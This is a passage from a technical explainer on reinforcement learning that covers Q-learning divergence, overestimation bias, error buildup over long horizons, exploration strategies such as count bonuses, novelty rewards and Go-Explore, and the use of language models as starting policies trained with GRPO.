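| Best Q-values | Nothing is random | Yes |
| Best Q-values and best state values, in all states | The planner knows all the features in advance | Yes |
| Best Q-values and best state values, in reachable states only | Rewards are random and there are many actions | Not in general |
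| Best Q-values only | Rewards are random and there are many actions | Not in general |

The case without randomness is easy because each surprising run reduces the number of unknown dimensions by at least one, so there can be at most d such runs.

### How estimates can grow without limit

Q-learning can also fail when the formula is able to represent every true value exactly. Suppose a run starts in state A, where the only action, "go", leads to state B. In B the agent can "continue" or "stop", and either one ends the run. All rewards are zero, so every true Q-value is zero. The formula has a single weight:

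Q(A, go) = w, Q(B, continue) = 2w, Q(B, stop) = 0

Every estimate is correct when w = 0. But suppose w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target for "go" is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so an update on that step changes w to w + 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 1.08w. After 100 such updates, w is about 2,200. It keeps growing because whenever the estimate for A rises, the estimate for B rises twice as much, which raises the next target for A.

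An update on "continue" has a target of zero and a feature of 2, so it changes w to w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w. An agent that follows its own estimates always continues in B, so each run multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648 and w shrinks towards zero. But if the agent learns from the records of an operator who nearly always stopped, "continue" updates are too rare to offset the growth from "go". The estimates grow without limit if "go" appears at least seven times as often as "continue".

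This divergence needs three ingredients, and removing any of them prevents it here:

- **Function approximation.** In a table, an update on "go" can't change the entry for "continue".
- **Bootstrapping.** If the target were the reward the agent actually collected, it would be zero, and each "go" update would shrink w by 10%.
- **Data from another policy.** The agent's own policy would supply enough "continue" steps.

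Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* that it is a common explanation for instability in Q-learning.

In 2013, DeepMind researchers made the combination usable in practice with the *deep Q-network*, or DQN, which they introduced to play Atari games. DQN estimates Q-values with a neural network. The agent stores its transitions and trains the network on random samples of them, which is called *experience replay*. Consecutive steps are usually similar, and training on them in order can overwrite what the network learned from other situations, as happened to the estimate for 40% after the flood. Random samples mix old and new situations. But replay doesn't remove any of the three ingredients, and it adds data from the agent's earlier policies.

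The second remedy, which later versions of DQN added, is a *target network*, a slowly changing copy of the main network that supplies the estimates in the targets. A common update rule is θ̄ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄, where θ is the main network's parameters, θ̄ is the copy's, and τ is much smaller than 1. In the example with "go" and "continue", τ = 0.005 reduces the growth from 8% per update to about 0.4%. The estimates still diverge, but much more slowly, which leaves more time for updates on other data to correct them.

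Divergence remains a practical problem. Abraham and colleagues trained networks with ordinary one-step targets to steer a simulated humanoid through a giant maze. The reward was never positive, so no true Q-value could be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs, the average estimate rose above zero and kept growing, to more than 900.

### Overestimation grows with the number of actions

The maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if each estimate is correct on average, because taking the maximum favours estimates that happen to be too high. For example, if all actions have a true value of zero and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error, the highest estimate will be above zero on average.

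| Number of actions | Average of the largest estimate, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

The growth is slow if the noise stays the same, but with a fixed number of trials, adding actions leaves fewer trials for each and makes the estimates noisier. If rewards have a standard deviation of 10 and the agent divides 10,000 trials evenly, the largest average reward is about 0.8 with 20 actions and 2.2 with 80.

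Bootstrapping multiplies the error. If every action returns the agent to the same state and γ = 0.95, the largest Q-value in a table that fits these records exactly is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the largest average reward. This Q-value is about 17 with 20 actions and 43 with 80, although the true value is zero in both cases.

*Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran Q-learning for 10,000 updates on a similar problem with one state and the same reward noise. Q-learning overestimated the best value for every number of actions tested, and the error was largest with 80 actions.

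They also tested Double Q-learning, which keeps two tables. One picks the action and the other supplies its value, so a chance overestimate in the first doesn't inflate the target. This method underestimated the best value, and the error was again largest with 80 actions.

One method uses two tables of action values. It picks a shortlist of K actions from the first table and takes the second table's maximum over that list. Setting K to 1 gives Double Q-learning, which can underestimate values, while including all the actions brings back the overestimation of ordinary Q-learning. A value in between can balance the two errors, but the designer has to find it. On the Asterix game, the method's average return was at least 53% higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

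Overestimation is a problem because it raises the estimated values of some actions more than others. Rarely tried actions have the noisiest estimates, so they often look best. An agent that can try these actions will discover the error, but one that learns only from a fixed dataset can't, so the dataset's coverage matters much more.

### Small errors add up over long tasks

Training a Q-network usually means reducing the gap between each estimate and its one-step target. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows why a small gap can hide a large error. Along a path without discounting or randomness, define the gap at step t as

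eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁

The true values satisfy the same equation with a gap of zero. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that eₜ is the value error at step t minus the value error at step t + 1. If the value at the end of the path is exactly right, adding up all the later gaps leaves only the error at the present step:

error at step t = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_{H−1}

Suppose a task lasts 1,000 steps and every estimate is 0.01 above its target. The average squared gap, which is the training loss, is 0.0001, but the gaps add up, so the estimate at the start is too high by 10. If the gaps were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be about 0.3. With a discount factor below 1, the gaps build up only over roughly the effective horizon.

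*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more data solves this problem. The experiments used four simulated tasks: moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two versions of a button puzzle with the arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents learned from fixed datasets of up to a billion transitions, about 1,000 times the usual size. The experiments removed other difficulties, such as poor data coverage and learning from images.

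One imitation method and three standard reinforcement learning methods were tested on four tasks. None solved all four, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes, even with a billion transitions. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve them. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same scripted policies, so poor coverage in the data is unlikely to explain the failures.

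To isolate the effect of the horizon, Park and colleagues also built a combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A plain table could handle this task, since it has only 8,192 pairs, no noise and data on every pair. The researchers compared ordinary DQN with a version that uses *n-step targets*. These add up n recorded rewards before using an estimate:

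rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ,a′)

With n = 64, a chain of 4,096 estimates becomes a chain of 64. The one-step and 64-step versions had similar gaps to their own targets, but the one-step version's Q-values had much larger errors, which increased with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning made little or no difference.

Xu and colleagues repeated this test and found that the one-step error grew about a thousandfold when the lock became eight times longer. If the gaps had been independent and constant in size, the error would have grown only about threefold, so the gaps must have become larger or tended to point in the same direction.

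On the four main tasks, n-step targets improved several results without any change to the network. On the eight-cube task, however, shortening the chain of value estimates wasn't enough, and success also required breaking the policy into shorter parts. Choosing the next small movement towards a distant goal may be hard for a network even if the Q-values are perfect.

SHARSA, the method the paper proposes, shortens both. An imitation model generates several subgoals, a value function picks the best, and a second imitation model chooses actions that lead there. SHARSA was the only method with meaningful success on all four tasks, but it didn't master them all. It also assumes that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are nearly optimal.

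### Longer targets without copying bad actions

An n-step target includes the consequences of the recorded actions, so a good first action can look bad because a poor one followed it. Longer targets contain fewer uncertain estimates but more of these poor actions. Two methods from 2026 try to avoid this trade-off.

Long-Horizon Q-Learning (LQL) keeps the one-step target and adds the rule that following the recorded actions for several steps and then acting optimally can't be better than acting optimally from the start. If three recorded steps each earned 1 and led to a state worth 10, the state before them must be worth at least 13, ignoring discounting. Training raises earlier estimates that are too low to satisfy the rule and lowers later ones that are too high.

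Abraham and colleagues tested LQL on the giant humanoid maze. One-step targets never succeeded. N-step targets succeeded in 38.4% of attempts with n = 4, the best setting, but in only 6.1% with n = 64. LQL with stretches of 64 steps succeeded in 75.7%. The rule holds only on average, so in a random environment one lucky record can push an estimate too high. But in tests with random noise added to the actions, LQL did at least as well as one-step targets at every noise level.

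For each recorded action, Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) uses an imitation model to generate N alternatives. It extends the target through the recorded action only if that action's estimated value is at least as high as all of theirs. Otherwise, the target stops there and uses an estimate.

| Method | Average success on six groups of tasks |
|---|---|
| HQL choosing among short sequences of actions | 81% |
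| HQL | 74% |
| LQL | 62% |
| 8-step targets | 49% |
| Choosing among short sequences, without HQL | 45% |

Xu and colleagues report these results for training on fixed data followed by practice. Only 23% of HQL's targets covered more than one step, and none covered more than six. The benefit seems to come from choosing which targets to extend, not from making them long. The method's weakness is that it evaluates recorded actions using the same estimates that are being trained.

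The ranking may also depend on the experimental setup. HQL reached 28% on the giant humanoid maze in these tests, whereas Abraham and colleagues report 75.7% for LQL with longer stretches of data.

### Joining short routes into long ones

For tasks where the aim is to reach a given state, the chain of estimates can be much shorter. Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, estimate the value of a long route by joining two shorter ones. If reaching goal g from state s takes k steps, its value V(s,g) is γᵏ. Going through some middle state w can't beat the best route, so

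V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w) × V(w,g)

Each round of joining can double the length of the routes the agent has estimated. A 4,096-step route therefore needs as few as 12 rounds instead of 4,096 one-step updates. Searching every possible middle state would bring back overestimation, so the method searches only states on the same recorded path.

Transitive RL assumes that actions have no random effects, which matters a great deal for irreversible decisions. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The lucky route takes 2 steps and the unlucky one takes 11. With γ = 0.99, the true value is 0.938, but Transitive RL approaches 0.980, the value of the lucky route, and more data doesn't correct the error.

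If the unlucky place were a trap with no route to the goal, the action would have an even chance of success or permanent failure. Its true value would fall to 0.49, but the method's estimate would still approach 0.980, as if success were almost certain.

Chowdhury and colleagues combine the joining rule with one-step targets, which average over random outcomes. These targets also let the method learn about pairs of states that never appear on the same recorded path. Average success rose from 32.5% to 42.2% on tasks with random teleporters, from 9.8% to 35.2% on tasks where the agent had to combine short recordings, and from 55.2% to 72.7% on ten standard tasks without randomness.

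### What a short horizon can leave out

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) argues that shortening the horizon can remove the information that identifies the best policy. In one example, a greedy action earns 1 on each of H + 1 steps, but taking it even once leads to a large penalty after those steps. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, always taking the greedy action earns 11 within the short horizon but −89 overall, while a patient policy that never takes it earns 0. A learner that maximises rewards only within the short horizon chooses the greedy policy, however much data it has.

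In another example, the first action determines the outcome, but the training data consist of segments that begin after that action and end before the outcome. The segments look the same whichever action came first, so no algorithm can learn the right choice from them.

These proofs don't apply directly to the n-step targets in the scaling study by Park and colleagues. Those targets end with an estimate of all later rewards, which can carry the penalty back to earlier steps. But this works only if the state after n steps shows whether the agent has been greedy. Otherwise, the estimate mixes greedy and patient histories, and the agent can't attribute the penalty to the right actions.

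Nidadala and Guthi call a problem *H-sufficient* if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the best policy. Success on a benchmark doesn't show that a new task is H-sufficient, so before shortening the horizon, a designer should list the delayed consequences that matter and check that each can be detected from either the segment or the state at its end.

### Symptoms to watch for in training

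The training loss alone can't show whether a Q-network's estimates are accurate. It is more useful to compare them with known limits, the returns the agent collects, and a second network's estimates.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values go beyond the possible range | Divergence | A slower target network, or more data from the agent's current policy |
| The loss is small, but estimates early in a run differ greatly from actual returns | Errors adding up over the horizon | n-step targets or subgoals |
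| Success rises with n at first and then falls | Poor actions in the records | A smaller n, or a method such as LQL or HQL |
| The best-looking actions have few trials, and a separately trained network values them much lower | Overestimation | Double Q-learning or a shortlist |
| Estimates for old situations get worse as the agent learns about new ones | Interference between situations | More varied replay |
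| More data stops helping, but the agent can learn a shorter version of the task | A horizon that is too long for the method | Shorter chains of values, and a policy split into parts |
| The agent reaches its goal less often than predicted when outcomes are random | Treating luck as skill | Targets that average over outcomes |

With rewards between 0 and 1, Q-values must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and a program can check throughout training that its estimates stay in this range with almost no extra computation.

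A designer can compare estimates with actual returns by running the current policy many times without exploration and recording the estimate at each step. The actual return for a step is the discounted reward that the agent collected from that step onwards. The designer can then plot the average difference between the two against the number of steps left. If the difference grows with distance from the end, the horizon is the likely cause. If it is large even one or two steps from the end, shortening the horizon won't fix it, and the features and the data are the first things to check.

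## Choosing how to explore

Longer targets and better networks help only once the agent has found some reward to learn from, and how soon it does depends on how it explores. With epsilon-greedy exploration, finding a reward can take billions of attempts even when the table has only a hundred entries.

### The combination lock

A *combination lock* is a chain of positions, each with only one action that leads forward. Suppose it has ten positions with ten actions each. The nine wrong actions send the agent back to the start, and it earns a reward of 1 only when it makes all ten correct choices in a row.

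If every entry starts at zero, every update before the first success has a target of zero. Correct and wrong actions therefore have the same value, and the agent picks among them at random. Each attempt has a one in ten billion chance of success, so the agent needs about ten billion attempts on average to succeed once. One more position would raise that to a hundred billion. The first check detects this problem through μmin, because an agent that chooses at random reaches the last position in only one attempt in a billion.

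An agent that recorded its wrong actions would need at most 91 attempts, because each failed attempt ends with one wrong action at a known position and the lock has only 90 wrong actions. Such a record would hardly help with the ten-digit door code, where a failed attempt rules out only the code that was tried.

Whitehead (1991) showed that without prior knowledge, Q-learning's search time can grow exponentially with the depth of the state space, and concluded that robots should learn complex tasks partly from others. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proved that a simple change to the task or to the table's initial values makes such problems tractable. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) traces the lock back to that paper and uses a version that takes up the first half of a run of H steps. If there are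 A actions and the table starts at zero, each run up to the first success has a probability of at most A^(−H/2) of opening the lock.

### When random choices are enough

Epsilon-greedy exploration is easy to program and often works. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes three situations in which it learns efficiently.

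- Random behaviour soon covers everything. They measure this by the *covering length*, the number of runs after which the agent has, with probability at least one half, tried every pair at every time step.
- Actions hardly affect what happens next. When a website picks an advert for each visitor, the next visitor arrives whatever it picked, so the agent never needs a long sequence of correct choices.
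- Small rewards mark the way. In one of their examples, an agent has just enough steps to cross a grid to a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the whole route. With a "breadcrumb" every few steps, it grows exponentially only with the distance between breadcrumbs.

In the combination lock, a small reward after every second correct action would bring the first reward within about a hundred attempts. But small rewards can also mislead the agent. In another version of the grid, they lead it into the wrong corner, and it then needs exponentially many runs to find the goal. The lock becomes harder in the same way if one wrong action at each position gives a tiny reward. The agent comes to prefer those actions, so with an exploration rate of 0.1 it picks the correct action only 1% of the time. Ten correct choices in a row then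 take about 10²⁰ attempts.

Designers often add intermediate rewards through *potential-based shaping*, which adds reward for progress and subtracts it when progress is lost, so that every policy's total reward stays the same. Dann and colleagues show that, when values are stored in a table, shaping does not change their measure of how well epsilon-greedy explores. They attribute its practical success to the starting values, which shaping can make too high or too low relative to the new rewards.

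### Bonuses for what the agent has rarely tried

Starting values that are too high can help the agent explore, because the high value of untried actions spreads backwards through the table as a reward would. Suppose every entry in the lock's table starts at 1, the most any action could be worth, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. After one trial each, all ten actions at the first position have fallen to 0.9, including the correct one. On its second trial, a wrong action falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because it leads back to a position where the best entry is now 0.9. The correct action stays at 0.9 as long as the second position still has an untried action, so the agent keeps returning to the second position until it has tried every action there.

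In a noisy world, high starting values can wear off too soon, and the agent may abandon a good action after a few unlucky results. Jin and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus to each update:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − αₜ) Q(s,a) + αₜ [ r + V(s′) + bₜ ], where bₜ = c√(H³ι/t)

Here t is the number of times the agent has tried this pair, H is the number of steps in a run, c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. V(s′) is the largest entry for the next state, capped at H. The table has separate entries for each step of the run, all starting at H, and the agent always takes the action with the largest entry. The bonus shrinks slowly and is still a tenth of its original size after 100 trials.

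The learning rate is (H + 1)/(H + t), which gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1/H of the trials, when the estimates for the next step were better. Weighting all trials equally can cause the exponential slowdown described in the first check.

With S states, A actions and T total steps, the regret is very probably at most about √(H⁴SAT). A more complicated bonus, based on how much the next state's value has varied, reduces this bound to √(H³SAT) when T is large. This is only √H times the tabular limit given earlier.

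For a lock with ten-step runs, it takes about H⁵SA runs, or ten million, before the first of these bounds falls below the most the agent could lose. That figure is pessimistic for a lock without noise, but it grows much more slowly than the number of attempts random search needs. Doubling the lock's length raises the figure to about 640 million, while random search goes from needing 10¹⁰ attempts to 10²⁰.

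Bonuses are much less useful when actions are nearly unlimited, because every untried action starts with the maximum bonus and the agent has to try them all. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) studies this in problems with a single state. It finds that standard bonus methods explore too much when there are more than about √T actions for T decisions, which is 1,000 actions for a million decisions. The best-performing agent drew a random subset of the actions and then took whichever looked best.

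Like taking the maximum over a random sample, this works only when many actions are nearly as good as the best. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) likewise finds that a greedy agent quickly settles on a good action while a bonus method is still in its first round of trials, but that the bonus method does better given enough time.

### Optimism and the untried button

Suppose a machine has two buttons. The agent has pressed the left one many times, earning 0.6 per press. It has never pressed the right one, so its table still gives that button the optimistic starting value of 1, the largest possible reward. The agent therefore presses the right button next.

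| What the right button does | Effect on the optimistic agent |
|---|---|
| Earns 0.9 per press | Gains 0.3 on every later press |
| Earns nothing | Loses 0.6 per press until the bonus wears off |
| Breaks the machine for good | Loses 0.6 on every later press |

An epsilon-greedy agent with an exploration rate of 0.1 would take about 20 presses on average to try the right button. An optimistic agent avoids that delay, and its optimism is valuable in the first case and does little harm in the second. In the third, it destroys the machine at the first opportunity. An exploration bonus depends only on how little the agent knows about an action, so an untried action that leads to disaster gets the same bonus as one that leads to a large reward.

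Leike gives the same reason why agents with the guarantee described in the second check must explore every trap. Cohen and colleagues add that the usual assumption that mistakes are recoverable is riskier than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for bell-shaped noise often does only slightly worse with other noise, but one designed for a world without traps can fail catastrophically in a world that has them.

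### When states never repeat exactly

Counting visits is no use if the count is almost always 1, as it is for camera images. A *pseudo-count* estimates how familiar an observation is instead. A model assigns the observation a probability ρ, trains on it once more, and then assigns it a probability ρ′. If these came from ordinary counts, with N sightings among n observations, they would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving for N gives

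N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For example, a rise from 2% to 2.97% corresponds to about two earlier sightings. An image that closely resembles many others gets a high count even if the agent has never seen it.

*Random network distillation* (RND) gives the agent a prediction error as an extra reward. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second network learns to reproduce its outputs for everything the agent observes. The second network makes larger errors on unfamiliar observations, so the agent receives more reward for reaching them.

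Neither method requires the agent to try every action in every state, because the bonus depends on where the agent ends up. When thousands of actions lead somewhere new, the agent only needs to find one of them. But if only one action in a million does, the bonus can't identify it until the agent has taken it.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, argue that training a policy to collect novelty rewards is inefficient because the rewards keep changing as places become familiar. They also note that RND can keep treating random observations as new, so an agent might stay in front of a television showing static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) deals with this by monitoring learning progress, which stops when there is nothing left to learn. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, this method made progress within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

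### Acting on a sampled world

*Posterior sampling*, also called Thompson sampling, replaces the bonus with a random guess about the whole environment:

1. Give each possible world a probability, based on prior knowledge and the evidence so far.
2. Draw one world at random according to these probabilities.
3. Follow the best policy for that world for a while.
4. Update the probabilities and draw again.

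Suppose an agent knows how the combination lock works but not which actions are correct. Every world it samples contains a complete combination, so it tries that combination from the start. After the first wrong action, it rules out every world with that action in that position. The agent opens the lock after 46 attempts on average.

Leike notes that the agent must explore for a whole effective horizon at a time, so it also has to keep to its guess for that long. In a long corridor with a possible reward at each end, an agent that drew a new guess about the world at every step could keep turning round before it reached either end.

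Listing all possible worlds is impractical in large problems. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) uses a neural network instead. The program switches off a random selection of the network's units, uses the remaining units to draw a possible return for each action, and takes the action with the largest drawn return.

They point out that uncertainty about later steps has to pass back to earlier ones. If an action always leads to a room that the agent has hardly explored, an ordinary network may estimate little uncertainty about the action's value after a hundred trials, even though that value depends on what else is in the room. Their network therefore includes the spread of possible returns from the next state in its training targets, and the agent uses a wide spread as a reason to explore. This makes sense in the deterministic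 environments they study, but in a random environment some of the spread is due to chance.

With nearly unlimited actions, posterior sampling has to draw a value for each one. If certain actions are related under the designer's prior, trying one also provides evidence about the others. If they are unrelated under the prior, each untried action keeps some chance of being the best, and the method over-explores much as bonus methods do.

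Sampling a world gives no special protection against traps either. In the two-world problem, suppose World 1 has a probability of 99%. An agent that chooses the better bet ends up in the trap 1% of the time. An agent that samples a world chooses the other action 1% of the time, which raises its chance of ending up in the trap to about 2%.

### Returning before exploring further

The methods above must all return to a promising place before they can explore beyond it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) identifies two ways this goes wrong. In *detachment*, the agent loses track of promising places, for instance because it no longer receives a novelty reward for visiting them. In *derailment*, its random actions take it off course on the way back. With ten actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, an agent that has learned the way takes the correct action 91%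 of the time. It completes a nine-step return in 43% of attempts, but a hundred-step return in only 0.008%.

The Go-Explore method keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, goes straight back to it, explores from there with random actions, and adds anything new to the archive. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each image until similar ones look the same. It usually returns to a place by restoring a saved state of the simulator, so the return cannot fail.

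In the combination lock, if the program always returns to the furthest position it has reached, the tries needed at each position add up instead of multiplying. It needs about ten random tries at each position, or a hundred in total. With a million actions at each position and only one correct, it would need about ten million tries in total. That is far fewer than the 10⁶⁰ needed without returning, but still about a million per position.

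The recorded routes work only if every step happens as before. A second phase therefore trains a policy that can cope with random disturbances. The agent first trains from near the end of a route, then from earlier points as it masters each part.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a chosen shelf, with no reward for partial progress. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A count-based method that used the same description of places as Go-Explore also found none. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the final policies succeeded in 99% of trials.

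Being able to restore any saved state is a much stronger ability than being able to start again. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, assume only an action that takes the agent back to the start from anywhere. Their algorithm learns reliable routes to nearby states and uses them to reach states slightly further away. The number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the number of actions, because it tries every action repeatedly in every state it has learned to reach. Ecoffet and colleagues also describe a version of Go-Explore that returns to earlier states using a learned policy.

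### What happened on the hardest games

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge works much like a combination lock. To earn the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN with epsilon-greedy choice scored 0 after 200 million frames. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that no earlier algorithm, even with novelty rewards, had scored above 0 on another game, Pitfall, under random disturbances without a human demonstration.

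The table compares later results. MEME and BYOL-Hindsight are two of the strongest methods based on novelty rewards, and GowU is Mhammedi and Cohan's method.

| Player | Restores saved states while exploring | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | 4,753 | 6,463 | 1,187 |
| RND | No | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | No | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | No | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
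| Go-Explore | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| GowU | Yes | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

GowU runs a group of copies of the game, each taking random actions for a few steps. The program then picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by RND's estimate of novelty. Copies that have lost a life restart from that copy's state. If every copy has died, they go back to earlier saved states, so the program can recover even from a fall that can't be reversed within the game. Without the novelty estimate, exploration failed on Montezuma's Revenge.

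Knowledge of the game can matter more than the search method. Ecoffet and colleagues gave Go-Explore the player's room and coordinates, and in Montezuma's Revenge also the level and keys. It then averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, still nearly nine times GowU's score, and 102,571 on Pitfall.

GowU also learned to control a simulated hand with 24 adjustable joints. Its policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts at using a hammer, opening a door and moving a ball. Although the action set is continuous, random actions first succeeded with the hammer after about 27,000 frames on average. Many different movements can achieve these tasks, and the program also received a reward during exploration for touching the right object. Search time varied widely on the ball task, where half of the runs succeeded within about 70,000 frames but one took 8 million.

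Agents that learn from a single running copy of a game, without saved states, are much further behind. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) report the best results for such agents on ten hard games, with a median score 69% of the way from random play to human level. To their knowledge, no agent of this kind has scored above zero on Pitfall.

The Wayfarer agent replaces some single-step exploration with skills it discovers itself. A network learns features of the screen that change slowly during play, such as which part of the map the player is in. For each feature, the agent learns one skill that raises it and another that lowers it. In the game Private Eye, one of these skills took the agent all the way to a key item that takes about 600 correct single actions to reach. The agent's median score was 2.5 times as high with learned skills as without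 them.

A slowly changing feature can also be something the agent doesn't control, such as a timer. Wayfarer therefore trains the same network to infer which action the agent took, which favours features that the agent's actions affect. Skills shorten the search, but the agent still has to choose among all the original actions within each skill.

### Picking a method

Every method in this section deliberately leads the agent into unfamiliar situations, so none is suitable for a real system where an untried action could do permanent damage. The methods can still be useful in a simulator of that system.

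If mistakes are recoverable, it helps to estimate how hard the first reward is to find. *Success Probability of Exploration* (Zhang, Tang and Yao, 2016) proposes calculating the chance that a given strategy succeeds within a fixed number of steps by treating the task as a chain. For a rough version, one can list the choices between the start and the first reward, estimate the chance of getting each one right at random, and multiply those chances. If the result is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding the reward and 30,000 have a 95% chance.

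They also warn that the settings people use often differ from those in the proofs. One optimistic method, R-MAX, treats a pair as giving the maximum reward until the agent has tried it m times. The theory requires m to grow with the size of the problem, but people usually set it between 10 and 20, so the guarantee no longer applies.

| Method | Best suited to | With nearly unlimited actions | Resets |
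|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Rewards only a few choices apart | Rarely tries any particular action | Ordinary restarts, or a world where the agent can always get back |
| Bonuses from counts | Small tables with distant rewards | Tries every action, unless limited to a subset | A restart after every run in the version by Jin and colleagues |
| Novelty rewards | States that never repeat exactly | Works if many actions lead somewhere new | Ordinary restarts |
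| Posterior sampling | Problems where the designer knows which worlds are plausible | Works if the prior relates actions to one another | None needed if mistakes are recoverable |
| Return, then explore | Simulators | Works if many actions lead somewhere new | Saved states, or a reliable way back |

Epsilon-greedy is worth trying first if the agent can make the calculated number of attempts. If it can't, and a simulator can save and restore its state, returning to a saved state before exploring has the strongest results. Otherwise, count bonuses suit a small table, and novelty rewards or discovered skills suit image inputs.

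Until the agent finds a reward, its score can't show whether exploration is working. The number of different places it has reached is more informative, which is why researchers count rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. If that number stops rising before the agent finds a reward, running the same method for longer is unlikely to help.

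## Using a language model to propose actions

Starting from a policy that already makes sensible choices can help an agent that can't find its first reward. A *large language model* (LLM), a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, can serve as that policy. Because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, it can produce plausible commands, programs and plans for tasks it has never attempted. It can therefore act wherever actions can be written as text, even though the number of possible texts is practically unlimited.

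### A useful policy instead of an empty table

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one and adds it to the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the request plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually comes only when the text is complete. One can also treat the whole text as a single action.

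With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, texts of 20 tokens. Even if a trillion of these texts were correct, an agent that chose tokens at random would need about 10⁸² attempts to find a correct one.

A model that gives a correct answer one time in a hundred needs 100 attempts on average to produce one, and 300 attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. If only one 20-token answer is correct, the model can reach this 1% success rate with an average probability of only about 79% per token, since 0.794²⁰ is about 0.01.

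The search time now depends on how much probability the model gives to good answers, and hardly at all on how many texts exist. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this with a *coverage coefficient*, which is the largest ratio, across all responses, of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the starting model. If the best policy always gives one answer and the starting model gives it 1% of the time, the coefficient is 100, which is roughly how many responses the model must produce before a good one turns up.

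They prove, for a simplified class of models, that no algorithm can work with many fewer samples than this unless the objective strongly penalises moving away from the starting model. A clever algorithm can reduce the amount of scoring by choosing which responses to score. That helps when each score takes an hour of a person's time, but the model still has to generate the responses.

Working in stages can reduce the number of samples. A model that gives each of 20 correct tokens a probability of 50% writes the whole answer about once in a million attempts. If a checker confirmed each token before the model continued, each would take only two tries on average, as in the combination lock when the agent can return to its furthest position. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions about the value function, an algorithm can benefit similarly, with a running time that depends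 on the coverage of single tokens rather than whole texts.

### Training on groups of attempts

A common training method, called GRPO, repeats these steps:

1. Choose a task and sample a group of attempts from the model, for example eight.
2. Score each attempt. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and for a programming problem it runs tests.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's *advantage*.
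4. Adjust the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more probable and attempts with negative advantages less probable.

If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

This method samples texts from the policy and compares them with one another. It has no Q-table or learned Q-function, so it never has to find the largest Q-value among 10⁹⁴ texts. PPO, which is also common for language models, learns state values but still chooses actions by sampling from a policy. Yang and colleagues find that research on language models concentrates on methods without learned values and has left value-based methods like Q-learning largely unexplored.

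Scoring complete attempts avoids bootstrapping, so errors do not build up along a chain of estimates. But every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training makes those steps more likely too.

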